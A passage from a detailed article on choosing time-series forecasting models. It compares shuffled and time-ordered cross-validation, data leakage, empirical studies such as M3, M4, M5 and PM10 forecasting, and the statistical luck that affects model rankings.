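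Sliding simulation's success on the M-Competition series is evidence that rolling tests can guide selection. But Makridakis introduced rolling tests and separate tuning for each horizon at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. Separate tuning also leaves fewer errors to base each choice on, especially at long horizons. With origins 48 to 59, the shop would have 12 errors for its one-month-ahead choice, seven for six months and one for 12 months.

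### When shuffled cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which use only past values of the series as inputs, if the models' errors are uncorrelated. Cross-validation can predict month 30 with a model fitted to data from month 31. But if the month 30 error is uncorrelated with the errors in months 29 and 31, data from those months don't help the model predict it.

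The condition holds when a candidate contains a more suitable model as a special case. Cross-validation is therefore safe for an autoregression with too many past values, which it will penalise for overfitting, but not for one with too few. Suppose sales ran high all spring for a reason that no input captures. A flexible model trained on months 29 and 31 can learn that inputs like those go with high sales, and so predict month 30 well. In real use, it would have to predict month 30 without data from month 31. Forecasters can check for leftover correlation in a model's errors with the Ljung–Box test. Caceres and Hyndman, in *CVar*, built this test into an R function for cross-validating autoregressions.

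Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Write the sales in a left-out month as $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\tilde\mu_i$ is the prediction from a model estimated without row $i$, the expected squared error is

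$$E[(y_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2] = \sigma^2 + E[(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2] - 2E[\tilde\mu_i\varepsilon_i].$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, and the ranking should reflect the second. The third is zero when the rows are independent. In an autoregression, however, $y_i$ is also an input in the rows that follow, which are in the training set, so the noise in month $i$ influences the coefficients that predict month $i$. The third term is then generally not zero, and it can change the ranking because it can differ between candidates. The last month is an exception because no rows follow it.

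Bergmeir and colleagues treat the third term as approximately zero. Lusompa agrees that it vanishes as the series grows, and proves that it exists in short series but does not measure its size. In Bergmeir and colleagues' simulations, ordinary cross-validation did better than out-of-sample tests. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that those simulations used series of only 200 values, so the bias is probably small in practice for models that fit the data well. They also note that the comparison was uneven because cross-validation averaged several estimates, while the out-of-sample test had one origin.

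Changing conditions are a more serious problem for shuffled tests. The argument for shuffling depends on the series being stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the correlations between its values stay the same over time. If sales drift upwards, the model in a shuffled test has to fill gaps between known months, which is much easier than forecasting beyond the last one.

### How close the estimates come to later error

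Cerqueira and colleagues compared 11 procedures for estimating a forecasting model's error, using 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology. Each series had at least 500 observations, mostly at high frequencies such as hourly or daily. Each procedure estimated the model's error from the first 70% of a series. The researchers then refitted the model on that 70% and measured its actual error on the remaining 30%. For each series, they ranked the procedures by the gap between the estimated and actual error.

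Blocked cross-validation came closest to the later error, on average, on the 97 stationary series. Repeated holdout at random origins did best on the 77 non-stationary series, followed by the blocked forms of cross-validation. Shuffled cross-validation did badly on both groups and tended to underestimate the later error, whereas most procedures overestimated it. Repeated holdout beat the single holdout in both groups, which supports Tashman's advice. Among the block-by-block rolling tests, an expanding window did better than a sliding one.

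The result for stationary series is less certain than the one for non-stationary series. Shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series in *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019), a preliminary version with 62 series, but was among the worst in the final version. Both versions favour repeated holdout for non-stationary series, although the best procedure varied greatly from one such series to the next.

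Real series change in unknown ways, so Schnaubelt simulated the changes. Each experiment used 1,000 autoregressive series of 10,000 points, with the first 80% for estimating a model's error and the last 20% for measuring it. Error was the share of variance that the model left unexplained. The table converts the results for linear regression into the root-mean-square difference between estimated and measured error, in percentage points.

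| What changes over time | Last 10% as holdout | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Expanding window | Expanding window, scored on all later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Mean jumps | 10.4 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Coefficients jump | 8.5 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
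| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Cross-validation is slightly better when nothing changes, and also when changes are cyclical, because old conditions return. When the coefficients change permanently, tests that preserve time order are better. A sliding window performed almost exactly like an expanding one in all five cases.

Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model that predicts each value from the previous one. Let the true coefficient be $\phi_t$ in the training window and $\phi_v$ in the validation window, and let $n$ be the number of training observations. Without a correction for curvature in the drift, the share of variance explained is about

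$$R^2 \approx \phi_v^2 - (\phi_v - \phi_t)^2 - \frac{1-\phi_t^2}{n}.$$

The second term is the error added by drift, and the third is the error added by estimating the coefficient. If the coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.5, drift adds 0.01 however long the training window is. Estimation adds 0.016 with 40 observations and 0.00016 with 4,000. Cross-validation uses more of the data for training, which matters for short series. In long series, estimation adds almost no error, and a test that resembles the coming drift gives a better estimate of later accuracy.

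In the simulations, when coefficients shrank by 10% over the series, cross-validation was the better choice below about 2,000 observations. Most monthly business series are far shorter. With 10,000 observations, tests in time order were better once the coefficients shrank by more than about 6%, and testing on the last block alone was best above 18%.

These experiments measure how well a procedure estimates one model's error, not whether it ranks several models correctly. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares later counted how often the selected model was the best. Schnaubelt's test on shares in the S&P 500 stock index does offer a clue about ranking, because it covers three kinds of model, which predicted whether a share would beat the median return that day. The table gives the average estimated error rate minus the actual one, in percentage points.

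| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | -0.50 | -0.89 | -0.43 |
| Blocked cross-validation | -0.30 | -0.41 | -0.27 |
| Expanding window, scored on all later data | -0.19 | -0.17 | -0.18 |

All three procedures underestimated the models' error rates, but only the last did so by about the same amount for every model. Shuffled cross-validation underestimated the random forest's error rate by almost 0.4 points more than logistic regression's. On average, it would therefore rank the forest first even if the forest's true error rate were 0.3 points higher than logistic regression's. A difference of 0.3 points is meaningful in this field, where models typically get only about 54% of such predictions right.

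### Leaks that corrupt a ranking

Even a rolling test in strict time order gives a false ranking if the forecasts use information from after the origin. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines this leakage as using information to develop a model that would be unavailable for the prediction in question. Most leaks distort the ranking because they help some models more than others.

Preparing the data before splitting them is a common cause of leakage from the test period into the training data. Suppose the shop smooths its sales by replacing each month with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The smoothed value for month 48 then contains a third of month 49. A regression on smoothed sales therefore uses part of the figure it is supposed to predict, while a naive forecast from the raw figures doesn't. Filling a gap in the data by interpolation has the same effect, as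 does choosing input variables by their correlation with all 60 months of sales. Splitting the data afterwards can't undo this, so the forecaster has to repeat every such step at each origin, using only the training window.

Rows can also leak from the validation set into the training set. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examines neural networks whose developers cut the series into overlapping sequences before dividing those sequences into training and validation sets. Some training sequences then contain values from the validation window.

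The effect of a data leak depends on its type. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data rather than time series, scaling the variables before the split made little difference on average. Selecting variables before the split raised measured accuracy by about five points on two datasets but hardly at all on another. Duplicate records on both sides of the split were a bigger concern, especially for flexible models that can memorise them. Overlapping sequences in a time series resemble duplicates, so they are probably a bigger concern than scaling.

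Tuning on the test period is harder to notice, because every forecast may still use only data available at the time. If the shop checks its choice on months 61 to 72, dislikes the result and changes the model's settings, those months have become validation data, and the shop needs a later period for an unbiased test. Moving the split point after seeing the results has a similar effect. Settings such as the number of past values need a nested test, in which the shop tunes them at each origin with a second, smaller rolling test inside the training window.

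Revised data can leak later information into a test, however the series is split. Statistical agencies often revise figures such as gross domestic product months or years after publishing them. A researcher who downloads today's version and tests a model from an origin in 2015 gives it numbers that nobody had in 2015. This favours models that rely heavily on the revised series over those that use only prices or a shop's own sales. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the data as they stood at each origin, if an archive has kept them. Similarly, a test of an electricity model should use the temperature forecasts available at the time, not the temperatures that followed.

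### An air-pollution forecast that failed the rolling test

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. The models forecast the daily concentration of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, one to seven days ahead at one monitoring station in Elche, Spain. The data covered 2,350 usable days from 2017 to 2024.

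The study compared three methods. Persistence is the naive forecast under another name. SARIMA is an ARIMA model with seasonal terms, in this case for a weekly pattern. XGBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that builds many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. For a model $m$ at horizon $h$, the researchers defined skill as

$$\text{skill}_m(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{error}_m(h)}{\text{error}_{\text{persistence}}(h)},$$

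so a skill of 0.2 means an error 20% smaller than that of persistence, and a negative skill means a larger error.

In the first test, XGBoost was trained once on 1,645 days from 2017 to 2022 and tested on 325 days of 2023. Its skill was between 0.231 and 0.299 at every horizon, high enough that most forecasters would adopt it.

The second test used a rolling origin with an expanding window. The first training window covered 2017 to 2019, and the test moved forward month by month through 2020 to 2023, which gave 47 usable months. The researchers fitted all data preparation using only the training window. XGBoost's average skill one day ahead was now -0.192, and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. Its skill was around zero at two to four days and between 0.067 and 0.137 at five to seven days. SARIMA had positive average skill at every horizon, rising from 0.027 at one day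 to 0.203 at six days, then falling to 0.192 at seven. It beat XGBoost at all seven horizons, even though the researchers chose its structure on the 2017–2019 data and never revised it.

The rolling test's comparison between SARIMA and XGBoost is the most convincing part, because it scores both models on the same months. The "reversal" in the title is less well supported, because the study gives no score for SARIMA on the single split, where it might also have beaten XGBoost. XGBoost's standing against persistence did change between the two tests, but they differed in more than the number of origins.

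The rolling test covered four years instead of one, and its early months had much less training data. Coverage in 2017 was only 51%. The single split also gives one ratio for all of 2023, whereas the rolling results are averages of monthly ratios, so a quiet month can outweigh a dusty one. For example, if persistence has an error of 2 in a quiet month and 20 in a month with Saharan dust, and a model has errors of 4 and 12, the model's monthly skills are -1 and 0.4, an average of -0.3. If the errors are RMSEs and the months are equally long, its skill over both months together is 0.37. Scoring all three methods in both ways on 2023 alone would show how much of the change came from the test itself.

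The baseline may also have had an advantage. In the study's pseudocode, persistence uses the value from day $t$, while the models use data only up to the day before. If the actual code did the same, it put both models at a disadvantage, especially when forecasting one day ahead. That wouldn't explain why SARIMA beat XGBoost.

García Crespi and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to one station and a few types of model, and that they ran no significance tests. They also note that persistence may not be the strongest simple baseline at longer horizons. The study is good evidence that a model can look reliable on one split and then fail in routine use, but results from one station can't show how often that happens or whether SARIMA would beat XGBoost elsewhere.

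## How often the selected model remains the best

Researchers test early rankings by selecting models on the early part of many series and checking each choice in a later test period. In some experiments the selected model is nearly as accurate as the best one, while in others its error is about a third higher.

### Picking the best of 50 models

Cerqueira and colleagues tested model selection on 3,111 series of at least 500 observations, most of them daily series from the M4 competition. The 50 candidate models were different settings of 11 machine-learning algorithms. For each series, the researchers used the first 70% of the data to select a model with each of ten validation procedures, then compared all 50 models' one-step forecasts on the last 30%.

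The procedures found the best model in only 7% to 10% of series, compared with the 2% that random selection would have achieved. The selected model was typically almost as accurate as the best one. The table covers seven of the ten procedures.

| Procedure | Hit rate | Regret, all series | Regret, under 1,000 observations | Regret, longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
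| hv-blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Expanding window, in blocks | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Sliding window, in blocks | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

The single holdout was clearly the worst, and the other procedures performed similarly. Shuffled cross-validation did much better here than in the earlier tests of how well each procedure estimates one model's error, possibly because it underestimated every candidate's error by a similar amount.

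Cerqueira and colleagues also tried averaging each model's ranks across the validation folds instead of its errors, so that one very bad fold would count for less. This lowered the smallest regret for short series from 1.28% to 1.19% but slightly reduced most hit rates.

Cerqueira and colleagues call their regret figures averages but mention in passing that they are medians, and the arithmetic confirms this. The single holdout missed the best model in 93% of series, and the reported regret over those series is 0.67%. If the figures were means, the regret over all series would be 0.93 × 0.67%, or 0.62%, but the reported figure is 0.58%.

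The median regret doesn't show how large the worst mistakes were. For the single holdout on short series, regret had an interquartile range of 5.77 percentage points. Regret can't be negative, so at least a quarter of these series had a regret of 5.77% or more. Even with hv-blocked cross-validation, a quarter of the short series had a regret of at least 2.89%. Every procedure also had far larger regret on some series.

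The length of the series affected the size of mistakes much more than their frequency. With hv-blocked cross-validation, the hit rate was 9% for short series and 10% for long ones, but the median regret was about five times as high for the short series. Length may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers compared different series instead of shortening the same ones. The short series also had shorter test periods, so luck had more influence on which model came out best.

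### How a low hit rate can go with a small regret

Many of the 50 candidates were variants of the same method, such as random forests with 250 and with 500 trees, or five versions of the same linear regression with different penalties. Such models make similar forecasts, so it is hard to tell which is best, and choosing the wrong one matters little.

Suppose ten of the 50 models have test errors of 100, 100.06, 100.12 and so on up to 100.54, and the other 40 have errors of 110. A validation test that always picks one of the ten good models at random has a hit rate of 10% and an average regret of 0.27%, much like the better procedures in the table. Picking at random from all 50 models would give an average regret of 8.1%, so the validation test is very useful despite its low hit rate.

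If the other 40 models had errors of 100.6 instead of 110, the validation test's hit rate and regret would stay the same, but picking at random would give a regret of only 0.5%, so there would be little reason to run the test. Cerqueira and colleagues give a chance level for the hit rate but not for the regret. Their results therefore show that the selected model was usually close to the best, but not how much of that was due to the selection.

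### Four selection rules on monthly data

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, used fewer but more varied candidates. They tested 12 methods on 998 monthly series from the M3-Competition, each cut to 126 observations. The methods included the naive forecast, several kinds of exponential smoothing, Theta and ARIMA. Only some could handle trends or seasonality.

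The first training window ended at month 48. The researchers forecast up to 18 months ahead from there, then extended the window by a month and forecast again, until it ended at month 108. Months 49 to 90 were the validation window and months 91 to 126 the test period. At each new origin in the test period, they added the latest errors to the record and selected again. Their main error measure was the median of the MAPEs of all series.

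They compared four rules for choosing a method separately for each series:

- The fit rule picks the method with the smallest squared error one month ahead on the training data.
- The one-month rule picks the method with the smallest percentage error one month ahead on the validation data, and uses it for every horizon.
- The matched-horizon rule picks a method for each horizon by its percentage error at that horizon.
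- The all-horizon rule averages the percentage errors over 1 to 18 months ahead and picks one method for every horizon.

They tried each rule on all 4,083 possible pools of two or more of the 12 methods. The next table shows how often individual selection beat aggregate selection, which uses one method for all series. It covers pools of dissimilar methods, whose forecast errors had an average correlation below 0.7.

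| Rule | 2–4 methods | 5–8 methods | 9–12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 28% | 21% | 6% |
| One-month | 67% | 57% | 49% |
| Matched-horizon | 48% | 55% | 45% |
| All-horizon | 88% | 96% | 100% |

The fit rule usually did worse than the other rules, especially when there were more methods to choose from. This is consistent with the evidence on overfitting, but it doesn't show how well information criteria would work, because the rule had no penalty for extra parameters. The all-horizon rule did best, probably because it uses more errors for each choice. The matched-horizon rule uses exactly the errors relevant to each forecast, but there are fewer of them.

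The all-horizon rule's score of 100% overstates its advantage. The pools share most of their methods and all use the same 998 series, so the result is closer to one success than to hundreds. The gains were also small, with a typical pool's error at 7.4% under aggregate selection and 7.2% under the all-horizon rule. The paper is also unclear about how the single method for aggregate selection was chosen. In one passage, the choice is based on accuracy one month ahead, while another passage implies that both policies used the same rule. If the choice used only one-month errors, part of the all-horizon rule's lead may come from using longer horizons rather than from choosing a method for each series.

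### The gap between actual and perfect selection

The best single method for the whole collection, exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data, had an error of 7.3%. If the researchers had known in advance which method would be best for each series, the error would have been 5.3%, a reduction of 27%. Fildes and Petropoulos put the possible reduction at 25% to 30% across different groups of series, although their figures for non-seasonal series imply 36%.

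The all-horizon rule achieved only about a tenth of this gain. In the most favourable setting, a large pool of dissimilar methods, its error was 7.1%, which is 34% above the error of perfect selection. By contrast, Cerqueira and colleagues found a typical regret of around 0.3%.

The two figures are calculated slightly differently, since one compares two medians and the other is a median of regrets. But the experiments also differed in ways that would produce a real gap. On a seasonal series, a method that ignores seasonality can be far worse than one that doesn't, so choosing the wrong method adds more error there than choosing the wrong one of two random forests. The monthly test was also much shorter, with 36 months of data, while Cerqueira and colleagues had at least 150 one-step forecasts for every series. In a short test, more of the best method's lead is due to luck, which no selection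 rule can predict. Much of the 27% was therefore probably beyond the reach of any selection rule.

A newer experiment with a similar design has a similar gap. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares 24 methods, including neural networks and six pretrained models, for forecasting the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers on a marketplace for technical field services. The company's selection rule ranks the methods for each customer by their errors from earlier forecast origins, then averages the forecasts of the top three.

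Islam and Mohammed tested this rule using only the data available at each forecast origin. Its scaled error was 0.724, compared with 0.946 for the company's standard method and 0.540 for the best method in hindsight. The rule closed 55% of the gap between the standard method and perfect selection, but its error was still 34% higher than with perfect selection. On monthly sales data from Walmart, with seven simple methods, the same rule closed 65% of the gap.

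These percentages partly reflect the weakness of the standard method. It takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth, and it ranked 23rd of 25 in the comparison of all methods. Using one of the better methods for every customer closed 52% to 54% of the gap, almost as much as the selection rule. However, Islam and Mohammed identified those methods from a ranking that included the test results, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The selection rule also had an advantage, because it averaged three forecasts, which can reduce the error even if the ranking is poor.

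### Series with a stable ranking

Fildes and Petropoulos also measured how stable the ranking was within each series. They ranked the 12 methods by error at every origin in the validation window. For each series, they calculated the rank correlation between each of these rankings and the ranking by average error over all the origins, and averaged the correlations. The median over the 998 series was 0.45, with a range from 0.01 to 0.91.

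This is not a correlation between an early and a late ranking, and it is bound to be somewhat higher. Each origin's errors are part of the average with which they are compared. If the errors were pure noise and independent from one origin to the next, the correlation between one origin and the average of $n$ origins would still be about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or 0.15 for 42 origins. Long-horizon forecasts from neighbouring origins cover many of the same months, which would raise the figure further. A median of 0.45 is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting order than it seems.

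The researchers classed the quarter of series with the highest scores as stable. In these 249 series, the order of the methods depended mainly on whether they modeled seasonality. The four methods that did not had test errors between 8.8% and 9.8%, while the other eight had errors between 5.1% and 6.0%. In the 749 unstable series, all 12 methods had errors between 8.3% and 9.8%. Stable rankings therefore largely reflected the consistently higher errors of methods without a seasonal pattern, which a forecaster could predict from a plot of the data.

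Fildes and Petropoulos had expected individual selection to beat aggregate selection only when the ranking was stable, but their results support this less well than the two researchers suggest. The all-horizon rule beat aggregate selection in 71% of the 4,083 pools for stable series and 72% for unstable ones. Stability mattered mainly when the rule was compared with a simple average of all the methods' forecasts, which it beat in 83% of pools for stable series but only 50% for unstable ones. When seasonality is strong, including methods that ignore it makes an average less accurate, whereas selection can leave them out.

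A separate commentary, *Is there a Golden Rule?* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015), reports how one early winner performed later. ARIMA was the most accurate of seven methods in the validation window for 224 of the 998 series. The next table compares its error in the test period with that of exponential smoothing with a damped trend, which gradually levels off. A value of 1 equals the error of the naive forecast on seasonally adjusted data.

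| | ARIMA | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| All 998 series, 1–18 months ahead | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 224 series where ARIMA won validation, 1 month ahead | 0.897 | 0.906 |
| 224 series where ARIMA won validation, 1–18 months ahead | 0.939 | 0.933 |

The validation ranking contained information. ARIMA was clearly less accurate than the damped trend over all the series, but it was as accurate on the series where it had ranked first in validation. Even so, a forecaster who ignored the ranking and used the damped trend on all 224 series would have done equally well.

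### When one method for every series is enough

Choosing a method for each series can help only if different series need different methods and the early data show which method each one needs. Results for different groups of M3 series show how much this varies. Fildes and Petropoulos formed the groups without using the test period, and treated Theta as dominant in a series if it ranked among the top three methods in the validation window.

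| Group | Aggregate selection | All-horizon rule | Perfect selection | Pools in which the all-horizon rule beat aggregate selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 998 series | 7.4% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 94% |
| 608 seasonal series | 9.2% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 91% |
| 390 non-seasonal series | 4.3% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 22% |
| 428 series with Theta dominant | 7.9% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 48% |
| 570 series without a dominant method | 7.1% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 82% |

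Individual selection did best in seasonal series and in series without a dominant method. It failed in non-seasonal series, even though perfect selection would have greatly improved accuracy there. Simple exponential smoothing alone had an error of 4.2% in the non-seasonal series. Choosing separately for each series gave the forecaster more chances to pick a needlessly complicated method.

The similarity of the candidates mattered less than these differences between series. For pools of two to four methods, the all-horizon rule beat aggregate selection in 88% of dissimilar pools and 79% of similar ones. With five to eight methods, the figures were 96% and 95%. The gap was wider in some groups, such as the stable series, where the figures were 71% and 58%. Similar pools still produced the lowest error in several groups, because accurate methods can also be highly correlated.

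Fildes's 1989 paper *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* compared aggregate and individual selection on 263 series from a single organisation. The two were about equally accurate at short horizons, but at longer horizons individual selection did better, and the results of aggregate selection depended heavily on the sample used to choose the method. When Fildes ranked the methods over a wide range of series and periods, aggregate selection was about as accurate as individual selection and much simpler. Fildes and Petropoulos attribute this to the data, which came from telecommunications and had trends but no seasonality, and to the inclusion of a method designed for exactly such series.

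Relying on a single method can work much less well on company data. Fildes and Petropoulos applied their rules to 251 monthly series from a British maker of household and personal care products. A simple average of the methods had a typical error of 27.8%, compared with 29.3% for the all-horizon rule and 31.4% for aggregate selection. Each series had only 40 months of data, and the test used only two forecast origins, so the ranking of the three policies is uncertain.

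Choosing a model for each series can also make forecasts noticeably worse. In *4Cast Lab*, Gogas (2026) tested forecasting software that uses time-ordered cross-validation to select one of ten machine-learning models. On 59 monthly M4 series, Gogas compared the selected model with a simple benchmark, which was the naive forecast in about nine out of ten cases.

| Months ahead | Best of the ten models beat the benchmark | Selected model beat the benchmark |
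|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% of series | 69% of series |
| 3 | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 85% | 61% |
| 12 | 68% | 36% |

At 12 months, almost a third of the series had a model that would have beaten the benchmark, but the software picked one that didn't. The selected models had an average MASE of 2.21, compared with 1.37 for the naive forecast and 1.53 for using linear regression on every series. Gogas explains that cross-validation sometimes chose a flexible model, and later values then fell outside the range of its training data. Decision trees, for instance, can't continue a rising trend beyond the highest values they were trained on.

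Most of this problem disappeared when the models forecast the change in each series instead of its level. The selected models' MASE at 12 months fell to 1.31, close to the 1.28 of linear regression. Changing the target helped far more than choosing a model for each series, which was still no better than using linear regression for all of them.

The same software did badly on the US unemployment rate. Using data up to early 2010, it selected linear regression for forecasts 12 months ahead. In the test period, which ran to 2025, linear regression had an RMSE of 2.32 percentage points, 44% higher than gradient boosting, one of the rejected models. The naive forecast also did better, with an RMSE of 2.00. The test period included the jump in unemployment in April 2020, so this case is weak evidence of how selection performs in ordinary times.

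### From validation scores to final standings in the M5 competition

Forecasting competitions offer another test, because contestants choose their entries without knowing the final results. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the 2020 M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's daily unit sales over 28 days. Until the end of May, teams could submit forecasts for a 28-day validation window and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In June, the organisers released the sales for that window, and the teams forecast the following 28 days without any feedback. Each team could enter only one set of forecasts for the final ranking.

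Of the 5,507 teams, 415 beat the organisers' best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. If every team had entered its best submission, 672 would have done so. The other 257 teams, or 38% of the 672, had a submission that beat the benchmark but entered one that did not. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading validation scores were probably the reason.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with two others. A team with many submissions has many chances to beat the benchmark by luck, so the submission that looks best in hindsight may just be a lucky one. Some teams also didn't actively choose a submission. If a team made no selection, the system entered its submission with the best validation score, and 2,939 teams submitted nothing during the test phase.

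Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, examined the rankings more directly by running five models on five successive 28-day windows. The last two windows were the competition's validation window and test period. Two of the models used LightGBM, a fast form of gradient boosting, to forecast each product in each store, and then added up the results. The recursive version forecast one day at a time and used each forecast as an input for the next. The direct version forecast all 28 days without recent sales as inputs. A third model used LightGBM to forecast the total for each store department and divided that forecast among the products. The other two fitted a separate regression to each series.

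The scores in the table are the competition's weighted, scaled errors, averaged over products, stores and higher totals.

| Window | Recursive | Direct | Department | Regressions, added up | Regressions, reconciled across levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.852 | 1.032 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.706 | 0.779 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.592 | 0.594 |
| 4 (M5 validation) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.777 |
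| 5 (M5 test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.669 | 0.881 |

The rank correlations between successive windows are 1.0, 0.4, 0.0 and 0.6. A forecaster who relied on the validation window would have chosen the recursive model and had a regret of 29% in the test period. One who averaged the first four windows would have chosen the department model and had a regret of 11%. This is only one example, but it fits Tashman's advice to test on several periods.

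The competition's fourth-placed team, which used a variant of the direct model, also saw its score change, from 0.613 in the validation window to 0.535 in the test period, which surprised the team. The winning team's combination of six models also did unusually well in the final window. The department model had a lower error than this combination in each of the four earlier windows. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery", though they built the department model after the competition, when the test data were already public.

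The ranking was much steadier for individual products, where the recursive model came first in all five windows. For Walmart's total sales, it ranked anywhere from first to last. Ma and Fildes attribute the difference to how errors add up. Errors largely cancel out in the total when a model forecasts some products too high and others too low, but they accumulate when it misses in the same direction for thousands of products. The extent to which each model's errors went in the same direction changed from one window to the next, so a model could remain the best for individual products and still fall in the ranking for total sales.

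## Sampling error and the number of models compared

A ranking can change from one period to the next even if every model's true accuracy stays the same. Each period contains a limited number of forecast errors, so which model ranks first depends partly on luck. The more models a forecaster compares, the more luck is likely to have improved the top model's score.

### Two models and a limited number of errors

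Suppose model A is truly more accurate than model B. Let $\delta$ be the mean loss differential, meaning how much higher B's loss would be on average over an unlimited number of periods, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the differential from one period to the next. Over $n$ independent periods, the average differential varies around $\delta$ with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. A ranks first whenever this average is positive, which has a probability of about

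$$P(\text{A ranks first}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

If $\delta = 0.1s$, A ranks first 64% of the time with 12 errors, 84% with 100, and 95% with about 270. A difference of $0.1s$ is not trivial. If both models have normal errors with a variance of about $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $c$, the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of about $2\sigma^2\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A $\delta$ of $0.1s$ is therefore a 20% difference in mean squared error if the models' errors are uncorrelated, and 9% if $c = 0.9$. Models with highly correlated errors are easier to compare because most shocks affect both and cancel out.

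The same luck affects a later check on the ranking. If the validation window and the test period each have 12 errors, the two rankings of A and B agree 54% of the time, barely more often than by chance. With 100 errors in each, they agree 73% of the time.

These figures assume that the loss differentials are independent. If B does unusually badly in one month, it often does badly in the next month too, so the second month adds less new information. Let $r_k$ be the correlation between differentials $k$ periods apart. The effective number of independent errors is

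$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right) r_k}.$$

Suppose the differentials of adjacent months have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further month of separation. Then 12 differentials give about as much information as 4.5 independent ones, and 100 give about as much as 34. With $\delta = 0.1s$, the correlation lowers the chance of ranking A first from 64% to 58% for 12 months and from 84% to 72% for 100 months. Overlapping long-horizon forecasts tend to have correlated differentials.

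### Many models, and the luck of the winner

With many models, the chance of a correct ranking depends on how much their true average losses differ. Suppose model $i$ has a true average loss of $a_i$, which varies across the models with variance $\tau^2$. Its observed average loss over $n$ periods is $a_i$ plus noise with variance $\nu^2/n$. This noise excludes shocks that raise every model's loss equally, since they don't affect the ranking.

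If the noise in two equally long windows is independent, only $a_i$ is common to both, so the covariance between the models' early and late losses is $\tau^2$. The losses in each window have a variance of $\tau^2 + \nu^2/n$. The expected correlation between early and late losses is therefore about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \nu^2/n}.$$

With $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\nu^2 = 24$, the correlation between two windows is 0.33 if each covers 12 periods and 0.67 if each covers 48. If all the variables are normally distributed, the rank correlations are slightly lower, at 0.32 and 0.65. A rank correlation of about a third between two years of monthly results therefore does not prove that the models' relative skill has changed.

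Part of the disagreement comes from the limited length of the test period. With an infinitely long test period, the correlation with a 12-period validation window would be 0.58 instead of 0.33.

The same ratio shows how much of a model's early lead is likely to last. With 12 periods, a model that was 3 points better than average in the validation window will on average be 1 point better in the test period.

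An early lead is especially misleading when a model is picked because it ranks first. The largest of 50 independent standard normal draws is 2.25 on average, so the top-ranked of 50 equally good models will look about 2.25 standard errors better than average. With $\nu^2 = 24$ and 12 periods, the standard error is 1.41, so a model with no advantage would appear to be 3.2 points better than average.

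The next table adds real differences between the models, with $\tau^2 = 1$. It gives the average lead, in points, over a typical candidate after a validation window of 12 periods.

| Number of models | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Comparing more models makes the winner's score less reliable and widens the gap between the chosen model and the best one available. But the chosen model also tends to be more accurate, provided the added models are as good on average as the original ones and their scores are no noisier. Adding models that are worse on average or have noisier scores can make the choice worse, because some of them will win by luck.

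The calculation also assumes that each model's noise is independent. Fifty versions of the same algorithm make similar errors, so they offer far fewer than 50 chances of a lucky result.

### Tests of equal accuracy

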